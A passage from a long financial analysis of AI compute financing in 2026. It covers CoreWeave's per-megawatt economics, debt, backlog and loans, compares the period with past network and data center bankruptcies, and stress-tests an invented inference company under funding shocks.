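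Some of the equipment was also cheaper. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate from the research firm Bernstein of $5.9 million for each GB200 rack, including $2.5 million for the building and other infrastructure. The whole site would cost about $35 million per megawatt, including about $20 million for computing hardware. At that equipment price, revenue of $9 million gives coverage of about 1.2.

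CoreWeave's fleet as a whole may not have been that cheap. In the third quarter, its depreciation and amortization ran at an annual rate of about $4.7 million per megawatt. Over a six-year accounting life, that implies an original cost of about $28 million per megawatt, although some of it is for site equipment and acquired businesses. The low average is therefore probably due more to old contract prices than to cheap equipment.

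### The rent a serving company can afford

The data center has coverage of 1.3 at a yearly rent of $13.1 million per megawatt, or about $3.43 per GPU-hour. The serving company in Tunguz's model bills its customers $15 million per megawatt, so its gross margin at that rent would be 13%. After the assumed $4.5 million per megawatt for staff and other costs, it would lose $2.6 million per megawatt a year.

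That serving company makes a profit only if it pays less than $10.5 million in rent. The new data center needs $10.9 million in rent to cover its running costs and loan payments, even with no safety margin for the lender. On these assumptions, no level of rent keeps both companies solvent.

Better technology could close this small gap. If the serving company collected 17% more revenue per megawatt, it could pay the $13.1 million rent and break even. Vera Rubin may well produce 17% more tokens from the same power, and the company could also raise its prices or keep its GPUs busier. But if the rent were $20 million, it would need 63% more revenue to break even. CoreWeave can get $20 million from customers that earn more from each GPU or have investors willing to cover their losses. Serving companies have to compete with those customers for capacity.

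### CoreWeave's third quarter

The next table compares the new megawatt with CoreWeave's actual results, which come from Tunguz's summary of its earnings release. The per-megawatt figures are the quarterly figures multiplied by four and divided by 1.6 gigawatts. The last column assumes $20 million of revenue, six-year depreciation and first-year interest at 7.5%.

| | CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | CoreWeave, per megawatt per year | New megawatt, first year |
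|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $9.2 million | $20.0 million |
| Running costs | $1.40 billion | $3.5 million | $3.8 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $2.26 billion | $5.7 million | $16.2 million |
| Depreciation and amortization | $1.89 billion | $4.7 million | $5.3 million |
| Stock-based pay and other items | $0.17 billion | $0.4 million | Not included |
| Operating income | $0.21 billion | $0.5 million | $10.9 million |
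| Net interest | $0.85 billion | $2.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Result before tax and other items | −$0.64 billion | −$1.6 million | $8.7 million |

Running costs, depreciation and interest per megawatt are fairly similar for the new megawatt and for CoreWeave. The new megawatt makes a large profit and CoreWeave makes a loss almost entirely because their prices differ. If CoreWeave's average revenue rose by about 17%, to $10.8 million per megawatt, and its costs stayed the same, its loss before tax would disappear. A similar rise in rent would eliminate the serving company's profit in Tunguz's model.

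CoreWeave's net loss was $626 million in the second quarter, when revenue was $2.58 billion and net interest was $640 million, Fortune (2026) reports. In a later quarter, the net loss was $709 million, up from $110 million a year earlier, according to Dina. The loss widened between the two quarters even though revenue grew faster than interest, by 42% against 32%.

### Which profit measure to use

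Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. CoreWeave's version also excludes the cost of stock-based pay. It was 2.7 times net interest for the quarter, while operating income was only one-fourth of net interest.

Depreciation accounts for most of the difference. CoreWeave has already paid for the GPUs it is depreciating, so the $1.89 billion used no cash during the quarter. Adjusted EBITDA is therefore the better measure of whether CoreWeave can pay this quarter's interest.

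But CoreWeave bought many of those GPUs with borrowed money, and repaying the principal takes cash. In the one-megawatt model, principal averages $5.8 million a year and depreciation is $5.3 million. Comparing adjusted EBITDA with interest leaves out both, so it makes a company with GPU loans look much safer than it is. Operating income includes depreciation, so it better shows whether the business can survive after it has to replace its GPUs.

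If CoreWeave stopped expanding, it would take nearly seven years to repay its debt, which is longer than a four- or five-year customer contract. This rough estimate assumes that CoreWeave puts all its adjusted EBITDA, now running at about $9 billion a year, toward the roughly $46.9 billion it owed at the end of September. It also assumes 7.5% interest, no taxes and no new equipment.

This test overstates how long repayment would take, because some of the debt paid for equipment that isn't earning anything yet. CoreWeave had about $12 billion of assets under construction in mid-2026, and if that much debt is left out, repayment would take a little under five years. Agrawal's claim that a typical first contract repays all the debt on its equipment is therefore plausible. But CoreWeave's overall figures leave little room for error, particularly since many of its contracts have already run for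 a year or more.

### The backlog

CoreWeave's defenders mostly point to its signed contracts. Its backlog, or contracted future revenue, rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September, which is 2.8 times its debt.

In *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI 'neocloud' provider…* (Edwards, 2026), Evan Schlossman, whose fund Neostellar owns CoreWeave shares, says the company's contracts are take-or-pay agreements with "extremely high-credit-worthy customers". He thinks it highly unlikely that Microsoft would go bankrupt and leave CoreWeave with unpaid bills.

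Microsoft has excellent credit, but CoreWeave's backlog also includes customers with weaker credit. OpenAI is another of its largest customers. The top three customers provided 72% of revenue in the second quarter, so one large default could leave many GPUs without a paying customer.

CoreWeave also can't treat its backlog as cash for repaying existing debt, because it has to build much of the capacity first and then pay to run it. At the third quarter's adjusted EBITDA margin of 62%, $132.5 billion of revenue would produce about $82 billion before interest and equipment costs. CoreWeave had more than 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September and had contracted for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power. Equipment for the other 2.9 gigawatts would cost about $93 billion at $32 million per megawatt. CoreWeave has already bought some of that equipment and may not need all of it to fulfil the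 backlog, but the cost is on the same scale as the cash the contracts will bring in.

CoreWeave's spending comes sooner than the revenue from its backlog, which adds to the strain. Edwards reports that the company expected to recognize 41% of its June backlog as revenue by the end of 2028. That is about $43 billion over two and a half years, while CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and sites in 2026 alone.

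Customers may also be able to leave if a site opens late. Oracle has served a force majeure notice on the developer of a New Mexico data center that may miss its 2028 opening. Such a notice can excuse a company from a contract because of events outside its control. Schlossman accepts that an event like this is one of the few ways Microsoft could get out of its contracts. A customer's promise to pay for computing even if it goes unused is worth much less if the neocloud can't deliver that computing.

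### Prepayments and new debt

CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. That would pay for about three months of capital spending at its average 2026 rate, or for racks with a total power of about 280 megawatts.

High rents make prepayments unusually large. A five-year contract at $20 million per megawatt per year is worth $100 million per megawatt, so a customer that pays 25% in advance provides $25 million, which covers more than three quarters of the cost of the equipment. The neocloud then needs to borrow very little, although it will collect less cash from that customer later.

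*CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Michael Intrator expects most of the money CoreWeave needs in 2027 to come from customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia, and only a "limited amount" from other sources. Agrawal expects less than $5 billion in new debt at the parent company through 2027.

That limit leaves out the separate companies that do much of CoreWeave's borrowing, so total debt could rise by far more than $5 billion. It rose by $11.3 billion in the third quarter, from $35.6 billion to $46.9 billion. CoreWeave has also set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares.

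Even a neocloud with very profitable contracts has to keep borrowing while it grows, so this constant fundraising, which critics see as a sign that the business can't support itself, isn't proof of that. If the owner in the model added one new megawatt every year, its debt would level off at about $91 million, as repayments on the older loans matched the new borrowing. If it stopped adding capacity, it would be debt-free in five years. If it doubled its new capacity every year, its debt would keep doubling too, even though the owner was making the payments on every site.

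Debt relative to revenue is more informative. CoreWeave's ratio of debt to annualized revenue fell slightly, from 3.4 in the second quarter to 3.2 in the third, and some of the new debt hasn't yet produced any revenue. But the ratio is still high for equipment that CoreWeave expects to last six years.

The risk is greatest if funding stops halfway through construction. CoreWeave would then owe money on sites that weren't earning, and could lose the contracts that were supposed to pay for them. Edwards cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 80% of neocloud providers will cease independent operations by 2030. That figure would include providers that larger companies buy, so it isn't a forecast of how many will default on their loans.

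### GPUs that have paid off their loans

CoreWeave's renewals give a rough idea of how much cash GPUs could produce once their loans are paid off. According to 24/7 Wall St., 130,000 of its GPUs come off contract in 2027. If these are H100s with no remaining debt, renew at $2.50 an hour and cost 45 cents an hour to run, they would produce about $2.3 billion of cash a year, around two thirds of CoreWeave's current interest bill. At $1.50 an hour, they would produce $1.2 billion.

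Much of that rent just replaces revenue that the same GPUs already bring in under their present contracts. CoreWeave benefits from no longer making loan payments on the GPUs. That benefit could still be large, but CoreWeave's total debt will fall only if it uses the cash to repay other loans instead of buying more GPUs.

### Leases that outlast the customers

Tunguz reports that CoreWeave's take-or-pay leases from Core Scientific last 12 years. If a customer signs for five years, CoreWeave still owes rent for seven years after that contract ends. At the lowest base rate of $100 per kilowatt per month, that rent comes to $8.4 million per megawatt, or $8.4 billion per gigawatt. Across all its landlords, CoreWeave had $16.3 billion of operating lease liabilities at the end of June, on top of its debt.

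This risk is manageable on a $20 million contract. After five years of loan payments, CoreWeave would have about $45 million left per megawatt, enough to pay the remaining rent several times over if it saved the money. A contract at CoreWeave's average of $9 million might leave nothing.

The long lease could even make money. CoreWeave can install new GPUs in the same building without waiting for a new grid connection, and the rent is small compared with what those GPUs would earn. If power is still scarce in 2031, a site at today's rent will be valuable. The lease will be a burden only if demand is so weak that CoreWeave can't fill the space or rent it to anyone else.

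### Nebius and Core Scientific

Nebius's third-quarter AI cloud revenue was about 27% of CoreWeave's. Nebius spreads the cost of its servers over five years, compared with six at CoreWeave, which would raise yearly depreciation in the one-megawatt model from $5.3 million to $6.4 million. The same business would report a lower profit at Nebius than at CoreWeave, though its cash flow would be the same.

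Nebius also has to repay its debt sooner, since its 364-day loan from Citi equals about 90% of its AI cloud's annualized revenue. It can't repay that from a year of GPU rent after paying its other costs, so it depends on refinancing, a share sale or customers' prepayments. A CoreWeave loan with monthly principal payments carries less refinancing risk. According to Tunguz, Nebius also spent more than $1 billion in 2026 on four acquisitions to build Token Factory, its model-serving business. That business could help keep its GPUs busy if other tenants leave.

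A landlord like Core Scientific earns much less per megawatt than the owner of the GPUs inside, and takes much longer to recover its cost. Foxconn's estimate for a complete site puts everything except the racks at about $15 million per megawatt, and Bernstein's 2025 estimate gives the same figure. At Core Scientific's base rent of $1.2 million to $1.4 million per megawatt a year, recovering that cost would take 11 to 12 and a half years, before interest. The GPUs could pay for themselves in two years at $20 million of revenue.

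Core Scientific probably spent less than $15 million per megawatt, because it converted bitcoin mining sites that already had power. A landlord building from scratch would need a higher rent or a loan of more than 12 years. Tunguz cites figures from the property firm CBRE that put the average asking rent at $165 per kilowatt per month for blocks of 10 megawatts or more. If tenants pay for electricity separately, the landlord would recover $15 million per megawatt in about seven and a half years, before interest.

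The landlord doesn't have to replace the GPUs, and it has a 12-year lease instead of a five-year customer contract. But it relies on the neocloud to keep paying rent after the neocloud's first customer contracts end.

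## What have credit squeezes done to suppliers of networks and computing?

When lenders stop funding companies that own networks or data centers, shareholders usually lose the most and lenders lose some of their money, but the equipment keeps running under new owners and most customers keep their service. This happened after the telecom crash of 2001 and, broadly, in two later data center bankruptcies. The squeeze on AI borrowers in autumn 2026 has been milder so far. CoreWeave's riskiest bonds fell a long way, but in December investors competed to buy its safest loan.

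### Global Crossing

Global Crossing borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fiber-optic cables under the oceans and across continents. Many rivals did the same, the price of capacity collapsed, and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Feeley writes that, by the company's own account, the network had cost more than $15 billion to build.

In December 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-linked company, paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized Global Crossing. At that price all the shares were worth about $407 million. Global Crossing still owed $200 million, down from roughly $11 billion of debt and preferred stock, so the buyer valued the whole network at about $607 million, or 4% of what it cost to build.

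The old shareholders got nothing. The creditors took the other 38.5% of the shares, worth about $157 million at the same price. Those shares and the $200 million of remaining debt gave the creditors about 3 cents for each dollar they had been owed, plus some cash.

Global Crossing's cables kept carrying traffic for years, and the low purchase price reduced what the owner needed to charge. A 10% annual return on the original cost would have required $1.5 billion of profit a year, but on the 2003 valuation it required only $61 million. This helped customers but hurt any rival still trying to repay the full cost of its own cables.

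The buyer had to wait until 2011, when Level 3, another network company, bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion including debt. That was roughly five times the 2003 valuation, though Global Crossing had borrowed more and bought other companies in between. It was still only a fifth of the original cost.

### Core Scientific and Cyxtera

Core Scientific, now one of CoreWeave's landlords, was mainly a bitcoin miner when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. The price of bitcoin had fallen and electricity had become more expensive. Celsius, a bankrupt crypto lender whose mining machines Core Scientific hosted, was refusing to pay the higher power charges. Core Scientific switched those machines off in January 2023.

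NYDIG had lent against some of Core Scientific's own mining machines. It took the collateral, more than 27,000 machines, and cancelled about $39 million of debt, or roughly $1,400 a machine. Core Scientific kept its sites, so NYDIG needed somewhere with power to run the machines.

Core Scientific left bankruptcy in January 2024 with about $400 million less debt. Its old shareholders kept around 60% of the company, which is unusually high for a bankruptcy and owed a lot to a recovery in the price of bitcoin. Five months later it signed 12-year contracts to house CoreWeave's GPUs. In 2025 CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in stock for the company, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer. The mining machines had lost most of their value, but the buildings and power connections were worth far more to an AI company than they had been to a miner.

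Cyxtera, which filed for bankruptcy in June 2023, was in a position closer to a neocloud's because it leased most of its data centers. It had about 60 sites, 2,300 business customers and $1 billion of debt that it couldn't refinance. Brookfield, a large infrastructure investor, bought the business for $775 million, roughly one year's revenue, and the shareholders lost everything.

Most of Cyxtera's customers stayed where they were. But US bankruptcy law lets a company reject leases it no longer wants, and Cyxtera gave up some of its sites. Customers at those sites had to move or reach an agreement with another company, even if they had paid every bill on time.

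### What fell in September 2026

The best-known figures for this year's squeeze come from Morgan Stanley, which counted $113 billion of AI-related debt issued by companies worldwide in June and only $23 billion in September, a fall of 80%. *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*, by 高, sets out the bank's breakdown, which is less alarming than the total.

No company sold AI-related bonds in the US investment-grade market in September, but most of the borrowers that stayed out could still borrow easily. Six large technology companies had already issued about $254 billion during the year, much of it in the first half, and Morgan Stanley had expected them to slow down after a busy summer. Amazon sold £4.25 billion of bonds in the sterling market instead.

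Riskier borrowers raised about $14 billion in September, or 60% of the month's total. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, raised about $10 billion of that, so the market was hardly open to everyone. Still, September's figures are not evidence that lenders abandoned weak borrowers for strong ones, since strong borrowers accounted for most of the drop in borrowing.

Morgan Stanley gave two other reasons for the fall. Developers were struggling with permits, power supply and local politics, and a sharp rise in interest rates had forced some projects to renegotiate their loans. It called the slowdown a pause and expected more borrowing in the fourth quarter. The bank earns fees from these deals, including CoreWeave's, so it had an incentive to be optimistic.

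Later figures mostly support it. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), published in late November, cites a market estimate of $599 billion for the year. Morgan Stanley had counted $466 billion by the end of September. If both figures cover the same kinds of debt and the $599 billion is a total to date, companies borrowed about $66 billion a month in October and November, up from an average of $52 billion over the first nine months. If it's a forecast for the whole year, fourth-quarter borrowing would average $44 billion a month, still nearly twice the September figure. Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* reports that the bank's June forecast for all of 2026 was just over $570 billion.

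### CoreWeave in October

The trouble in October was much more specific to weak borrowers. CoreWeave's shares fell almost 25% in a week, and the yield on one of its unsecured bonds rose above 15%. Parekh takes both figures from the Financial Times and Axios.

A bond's yield is the return for someone who buys it at today's price. When investors worry about a default, the price falls and the yield rises, because a new buyer pays less for the same promised payments. CoreWeave would have to pay roughly that higher yield on any new bonds, which is why it ruled out selling more at those yields. The interest it owes on bonds it has already sold stays the same.

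Investors can also insure a bond against default by buying a credit default swap. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that on 16 October, five-year swaps on CoreWeave cost more than 11% of the insured amount per year, which implied about a 64% chance of default within five years.

That percentage depends on an assumption about what bondholders would recover. Suppose they would get back 40 cents on the dollar, a common assumption. The insurer then pays out 60 cents after a default, so it breaks even if the chance of default is about 18% a year:

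11% ÷ 60% ≈ 18% a year, or about 60% over five years

Insurers also charge extra for taking the risk, so the default rate they expect is lower than this. The swap price is better evidence of how nervous investors were than of how likely CoreWeave was to fail. The price fell by more than 2 percentage points in the first week of December but was still more than double its June level.

Part of the worry was about leases. The New York Times, which Parekh cites, reported that CoreWeave had $72 billion of liabilities and 51 data centers, and that it signed leases of 15 years or more while renting out the capacity for shorter terms. Some investors compared it to WeWork, the office company that failed after taking long leases and renting desks by the month. CoreWeave rejects the comparison, and its customers do sign for years instead of months. But those contracts may not protect CoreWeave if a customer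 goes bankrupt, just as long leases did not fully protect Cyxtera's landlords when Cyxtera went bankrupt.

### Projects that had to wait

SB Energy, which is to be OpenAI's landlord in Ohio, put its planned share sale on hold. The Financial Times reported that the company hadn't yet completed any data centers and needed $174 billion to deliver on $430 billion of contracted revenue, most of it from OpenAI. At the planned valuation of about $50 billion, selling a fifth of the company would have raised only $10 billion, so it would still have depended on lenders for most of the rest.

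Firmus, a neocloud that rents GPUs to Meta and OpenAI, withdrew its share sale in October. Second Order by TKN reports that Firmus had up to $550 million of chip prepayments due by December for a site in Batam, Indonesia. A company in that position may have to raise money quickly on expensive terms or risk losing its place in the queue for chips.

Nebius got a 364-day loan from Citi. Second Order by TKN attributes the loan to traders in high-yield debt waiting for the US midterm elections on 3 November before taking on new deals. If so, Nebius borrowed for a year to get through a few weeks of weak demand for new high-yield debt. But according to Parekh, the chief executive has said Nebius has raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 gigawatts of planned capacity. It can't fund the remaining $200 billion or so with one-year loans.

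Banks can struggle to resell data center loans at full price even when the project is for an investment-grade company. Santander, Jefferies and other banks were trying to sell about $18 billion of loans for Oracle's New Mexico data center project. In September other investors were quoting 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 蕃新聞's *AI債務市場急凍* (2026), a Taiwanese report. If the banks sold the whole amount at 90 cents, they would lose $1.8 billion before fees. Standard & Poor's still rated Oracle at the lowest investment-grade level, but construction was late and the site's power supply was uncertain.

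Banks that cannot sell a loan like that have less capacity to make new ones. A delay in New Mexico can therefore make it harder to finance a data center in another state for an unrelated tenant.

### CoreWeave's December loan

At the start of December, CoreWeave sought another loan of a type lenders still favored. As in March, a separate company would borrow against a contract with Meta, this time $4.35 billion for six years. The banks initially offered investors 3.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate, a yield of about 7.6%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 were yielding about 16% at the time.

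Investors ordered more than $10 billion of CoreWeave's $4.35 billion loan, and the banks cut the margin to 3 percentage points (金融界, *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价*, 2026). The banks also closed the order book five hours early (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*, 2026). The final yield should be close to 7.4%, within the 7 to 7.5% range CoreWeave expected in November.

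Comparing this loan with the March one gives a fairly clean measure of how much the squeeze raised the price of CoreWeave's best debt.

| | Spring 2026 | Start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan backed by Meta contracts, margin over benchmark | 2.25 points | 3.00 points |
| Unsecured bonds, yield | 9.75% on new bonds in April | About 16% on bonds due in 2032 |

The margin on the Meta-backed debt rose by 0.75 points, which costs CoreWeave about $33 million a year on $4.35 billion. The unsecured yield rose by more than 6 points. Some of that rise came from a general increase in interest rates, and the two bonds may not be identical, but neither can explain much of a difference this large.

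The loan will buy Nvidia GPUs for a data center in Dalton, Georgia, that CoreWeave runs with Core Scientific. Core Scientific, which owns the site, mined bitcoin there before going bankrupt four years ago.

The lenders are relying heavily on Meta. Cape Fear Advisors notes that CoreWeave expected the loan to cover more than 90% of the associated spending. If the GPUs lost even 15% of their value before CoreWeave had repaid much principal, selling them wouldn't repay the lenders in full. In CoreWeave's published contracts, the customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing.

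### Money from shareholders and customers

On 7 December CoreWeave announced more than $9.5 billion of new capital, of which the loan was less than half. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) breaks down the total as follows.

| Source | Amount | What CoreWeave gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| Loan backed by the Meta contract | Up to $4.35 billion | Interest and principal, owed by the separate company |
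| Jane Street, a trading firm | $3 billion | New shares, and warrants to buy more at $95 |
| Other share sales | About $650 million | New shares |
| A new customer's prepayment | More than $1.5 billion | Computing, or in some cases a refund |

Jane Street is paying $60 for each CoreWeave share and the warrants that come with it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*. Cape Fear Advisors values the warrants at $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion in total, or $18 to $32 for each of the 50 million shares. Jane Street is therefore in effect paying $28 to $42 a share, which is less than CoreWeave's closing price of $54.62 on 3 December. CoreWeave's other shareholders bear the cost of that discount.

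Jane Street is also a CoreWeave customer, with a $6 billion contract. Part of its investment could come back to it as computing, much as Nvidia's investments can come back as chip sales. But Jane Street makes large profits from trading, unlike a startup that needs new funding to pay its bills.

CoreWeave says it has funded its existing contracts through 2027. Analysts expect it to spend about $46 billion on equipment and sites next year and to use up more than $27 billion of cash, according to 金融界. The new money covers about a third of that. Both could be right, since the analysts are probably counting contracts CoreWeave hasn't signed yet, and it can still draw on other loans. But the company can grow at that pace only if it can keep raising money in the markets.

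### Shutdown or selection?

Credit markets as a whole stayed open. Ehsan reports that US companies' investment-grade bond sales for the year reached $1.76 trillion on 26 October, passing the annual record set in 2020. AI was a large part of the increase.

Two of the largest equipment deals yet were also under way in October. Apollo led a roughly $40 billion financing to buy Nvidia GPUs and lease them to SpaceX. Musk wrote on 25 October that SpaceX had closed the deal, but Ehsan reported two days later that the deal had a binding commitment and hadn't yet been priced or closed. A second group of banks and investors lined up $63 billion, including about $43.5 billion of senior debt, to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom offered to cover part of the loss if the equipment later turns out to be worth less than expected.

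SpaceX still had to pay more to borrow. Ehsan puts the expected rate on the riskiest part of the debt at up to 8.75%, compared with 6.65% on the company's most expensive bonds from June. Both strong and weak borrowers faced higher rates, though the strong ones could still raise tens of billions.

Lending in October and December looks more like "a shift toward secured, investment-grade lending" than a shutdown, but that description leaves out the Oracle loan. Lenders seem to have wanted a customer with strong finances that was certain to start paying soon. The Meta-backed loan met that standard. Oracle's project fell short because the building was late, and SB Energy's fell short because its customer, OpenAI, needs outside money itself. Similarly, Morgan Stanley prefers secured debt but says that delays to permits, power and leases are the main reason data center debt prices fluctuate.

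A neocloud can probably still finance GPUs for Meta but may struggle to finance them for anyone else. CoreWeave hasn't sold a loan backed by customers with weaker credit since August, so there is no autumn price for that kind of debt.

### The central banks' warnings

The Bank of England warned about AI borrowing on 26 November, a week after a slump in technology shares. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks trouble in one market is becoming more likely to spread to others. So far, it found, spillovers had been limited and the UK financial system had coped well.

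The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and other commitments at over $4 trillion and expects AI companies to need still more money in 2027.

About $3 trillion of that $4 trillion is AI commitments that don't appear as debt on companies' balance sheets. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this figure from a US Federal Reserve study of seven technology companies. The commitments include more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and purchase contracts.

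Many of these promises are contracts that neoclouds and landlords borrow against. A neocloud's lenders see a safe customer, but that customer's own lenders may see only part of what it has promised. If investors decided that even the largest companies had promised too much, the Meta-backed loans that have held up best this autumn would look riskier.

Banks would also be affected. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and private credit funds involved in AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total includes lending to some of the world's most profitable companies, so it isn't an estimate of losses.

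### How 2026 differs from 2001

*美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve also compares the AI buildout with the telecom boom and thinks the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s. A chart in Parekh's article puts AI investment well past that level already, at 3.6% of US GDP compared with a peak of 1.1% for internet and telecom. The two comparisons must use different measures, but investment is very large by either one.

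| | Fiber, around 2001 | AI computing, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Carriers used only a few percent of the fiber they had laid | Most GPUs have customers, though some sellers now have unsold servers |
| Asset life | Cables last about 25 years | GPUs may earn for five to nine years; sites last much longer |
| Demand | Grew fast, but far more slowly than builders had assumed | Growing very fast, partly paid for by investors in AI companies |
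| Main borrowers | New carriers with large debts and little profit | Very profitable technology companies, and neoclouds that lose money |

Fiber was easy to overbuild. Most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench or hiring the ship, so a carrier could add many extra strands for little money, and better lasers then let each strand carry far more data. A neocloud, by contrast, can double its GPU count only by buying that many more GPUs and finding power for them. Parekh cites a Bernstein estimate that only about 35% of the US data center pipeline is credible. The power shortage that causes so many delays also makes a glut on the scale of 2001 much less likely.

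GPU owners are in a worse position than fiber owners because their assets have shorter useful lives. Global Crossing's buyer held the cables for almost eight years before selling. A neocloud's lenders can't wait that long for rents to recover, because by then the GPUs will be near the end of their earning lives. A powered building resembles a fiber cable more than GPUs do, since a new owner can keep it and replace the equipment inside, as happened at Core Scientific. This is Feeley's main reason for expecting buyers to want the sites.

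A forced sale of GPUs would also hurt owners who hadn't defaulted, because the buyer could undercut their rents. A buyer who got GB300s at 4% of their original price, as happened with Global Crossing's network, would pay about $2,800 each. Spread over three years, that is 11 cents an hour, and space, power and upkeep might add 67 cents. The buyer could make money at a rent of $1 an hour, while the new data center in the earlier model needs $3.43 to satisfy its lenders. GPUs are very unlikely to get that cheap while most of them have customers, but even at a third of the original price, the buyer could break even at less than half of that $3.43.

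Demand is the strongest argument that 2026 differs from 2001. Telecom companies planned for internet traffic to double every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. AI companies today are short of computing, and Fireworks' traffic grew about fourfold in eight months. The largest technology companies can also carry their debts, which Morgan Stanley puts at about 1.3 times their yearly earnings, but CoreWeave owes about five times its adjusted EBITDA.

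But some of today's demand depends on the same investors who fund the supply. In the 1990s, new telecom companies bought capacity from one another with borrowed money, and their orders disappeared when the lending stopped. OpenAI and many AI startups also spend money raised from investors, so a funding squeeze could reduce demand for GPUs just when neoclouds needed new tenants. Investors were still funding such companies as of early December. Baseten raised its $3 billion in the same week that CoreWeave sold its loan.

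## What would a funding downturn do to a serving company?

A funding downturn could raise a serving company's GPU rents or lower the price of its tokens. Long GPU rental contracts protect it from higher rents but make lower token prices much more dangerous. A downturn could also bankrupt one of its suppliers or make investors unwilling to buy its shares. These shocks can happen at the same time, but they affect costs, revenue and cash differently.

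Hostco, an invented company, shows the differences. It has revenue of $1,000 million a year, spends $600 million on GPUs and $250 million on everything else, and makes a $150 million profit. Take-or-pay contracts at fixed prices account for 70% of its GPU costs, or $420 million. The other $180 million goes to GPUs rented at the market price. The last column shows the same company with no fixed contracts.

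| Shock | Yearly profit with 70% fixed | Yearly profit with none fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | $150 million |
| Lenders stop financing new GPUs, and market rents double | −$30 million | −$450 million |
| Demand weakens, and token prices and market rents both fall 40% | −$178 million | −$10 million |
| A supplier of about a fifth of its GPUs fails, and replacements take two months | $42 million | $136 million |
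| Venture funding dries up, and startup customers cut revenue by 15% | $90 million | $90 million |

### Lenders stop financing new GPUs

A funding downturn may already be starting for weaker borrowers. Morgan Stanley counted only $5 billion of high-yield AI debt in October, down from about $14 billion in September. Volta Infrastructure raised all of the October total, at a yield above 11%, according to 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷，大摩警告新交易门槛抬升，“新云”债券波动或加剧* (2026). Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that some lenders had become reluctant to finance even deals backed by Google or Anthropic. That report relies on unnamed sources and came days after technology shares fell sharply. A month later, however, investors were competing for CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan.

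Higher interest rates alone wouldn't double GPU rents. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) estimate in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that a neocloud's pretax margin falls from 14.8% to 5.4% when its cost of funding rises from 5.62% to 10%. It would have to raise rents by about 11% to restore the old margin. That increase would cost Hostco an extra $20 million a year on its uncommitted GPUs.

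Rents would double only if GPUs became much scarcer, which could take a year or more because the GPUs arriving now already have financing. Rents were falling in late November even though credit had tightened. If a shortage did come, it could be worst for serving companies. Morgan Stanley expects the four largest cloud companies to keep investing, while lower-rated firms may have to cut back, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026). Many of those lower-rated firms are neoclouds, which supply most serving companies.

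If rents doubled, Hostco would have to raise its token prices by 18% to return to its usual profit, or by 60% if it had no fixed-rent contracts. Customers with fixed prices wouldn't pay the increase until their contracts ended. In *Inference as a Service*, faizank, the founder of a small host called SlashML, warns that fixed prices become a "hidden liability" when GPU costs change.

Hostco's fixed GPU contracts only postpone the damage from higher rents. If the contracts ended in three years and rents were still double, Hostco would start losing $450 million a year. Growing wouldn't help, because each extra $100 million of revenue would require $120 million in GPU rent.

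Nvidia's promises to rent unsold capacity from neoclouds could soften this shock. In Nishball and colleagues' example, a neocloud rents out GB300s for a year at $6.75 an hour, and Nvidia guarantees $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, which leaves the neocloud with $5.52. If customers stop renting, Nvidia rents the GPUs at the guaranteed price. The neocloud can then still repay its lenders, though its owners earn little or nothing. Lenders should therefore be more willing to finance GPUs for startups that want short contracts.

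### Token prices and rents fall

When token prices and market rents both fall 40%, Hostco's revenue drops to $600 million, but it saves only $72 million on GPUs:

$600 million − ($420 million + $180 million × 0.6) − $250 million = −$178 million

With no fixed contracts, Hostco would save $240 million on GPUs and nearly break even. If it were locked into old contracts, it couldn't raise its prices to cover them, because new competitors would be renting GPUs at the lower price.

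Hostco could make up for the lower price by selling more tokens. It would break even if it sold 74% more, assuming it rented the extra GPUs at the new market rate and its other costs stayed the same. Fireworks' traffic grew about fourfold in eight months, so a host that keeps growing quickly could do this. But prices might be falling because customers want fewer tokens. If volume also fell 25%, Hostco would lose $238 million.

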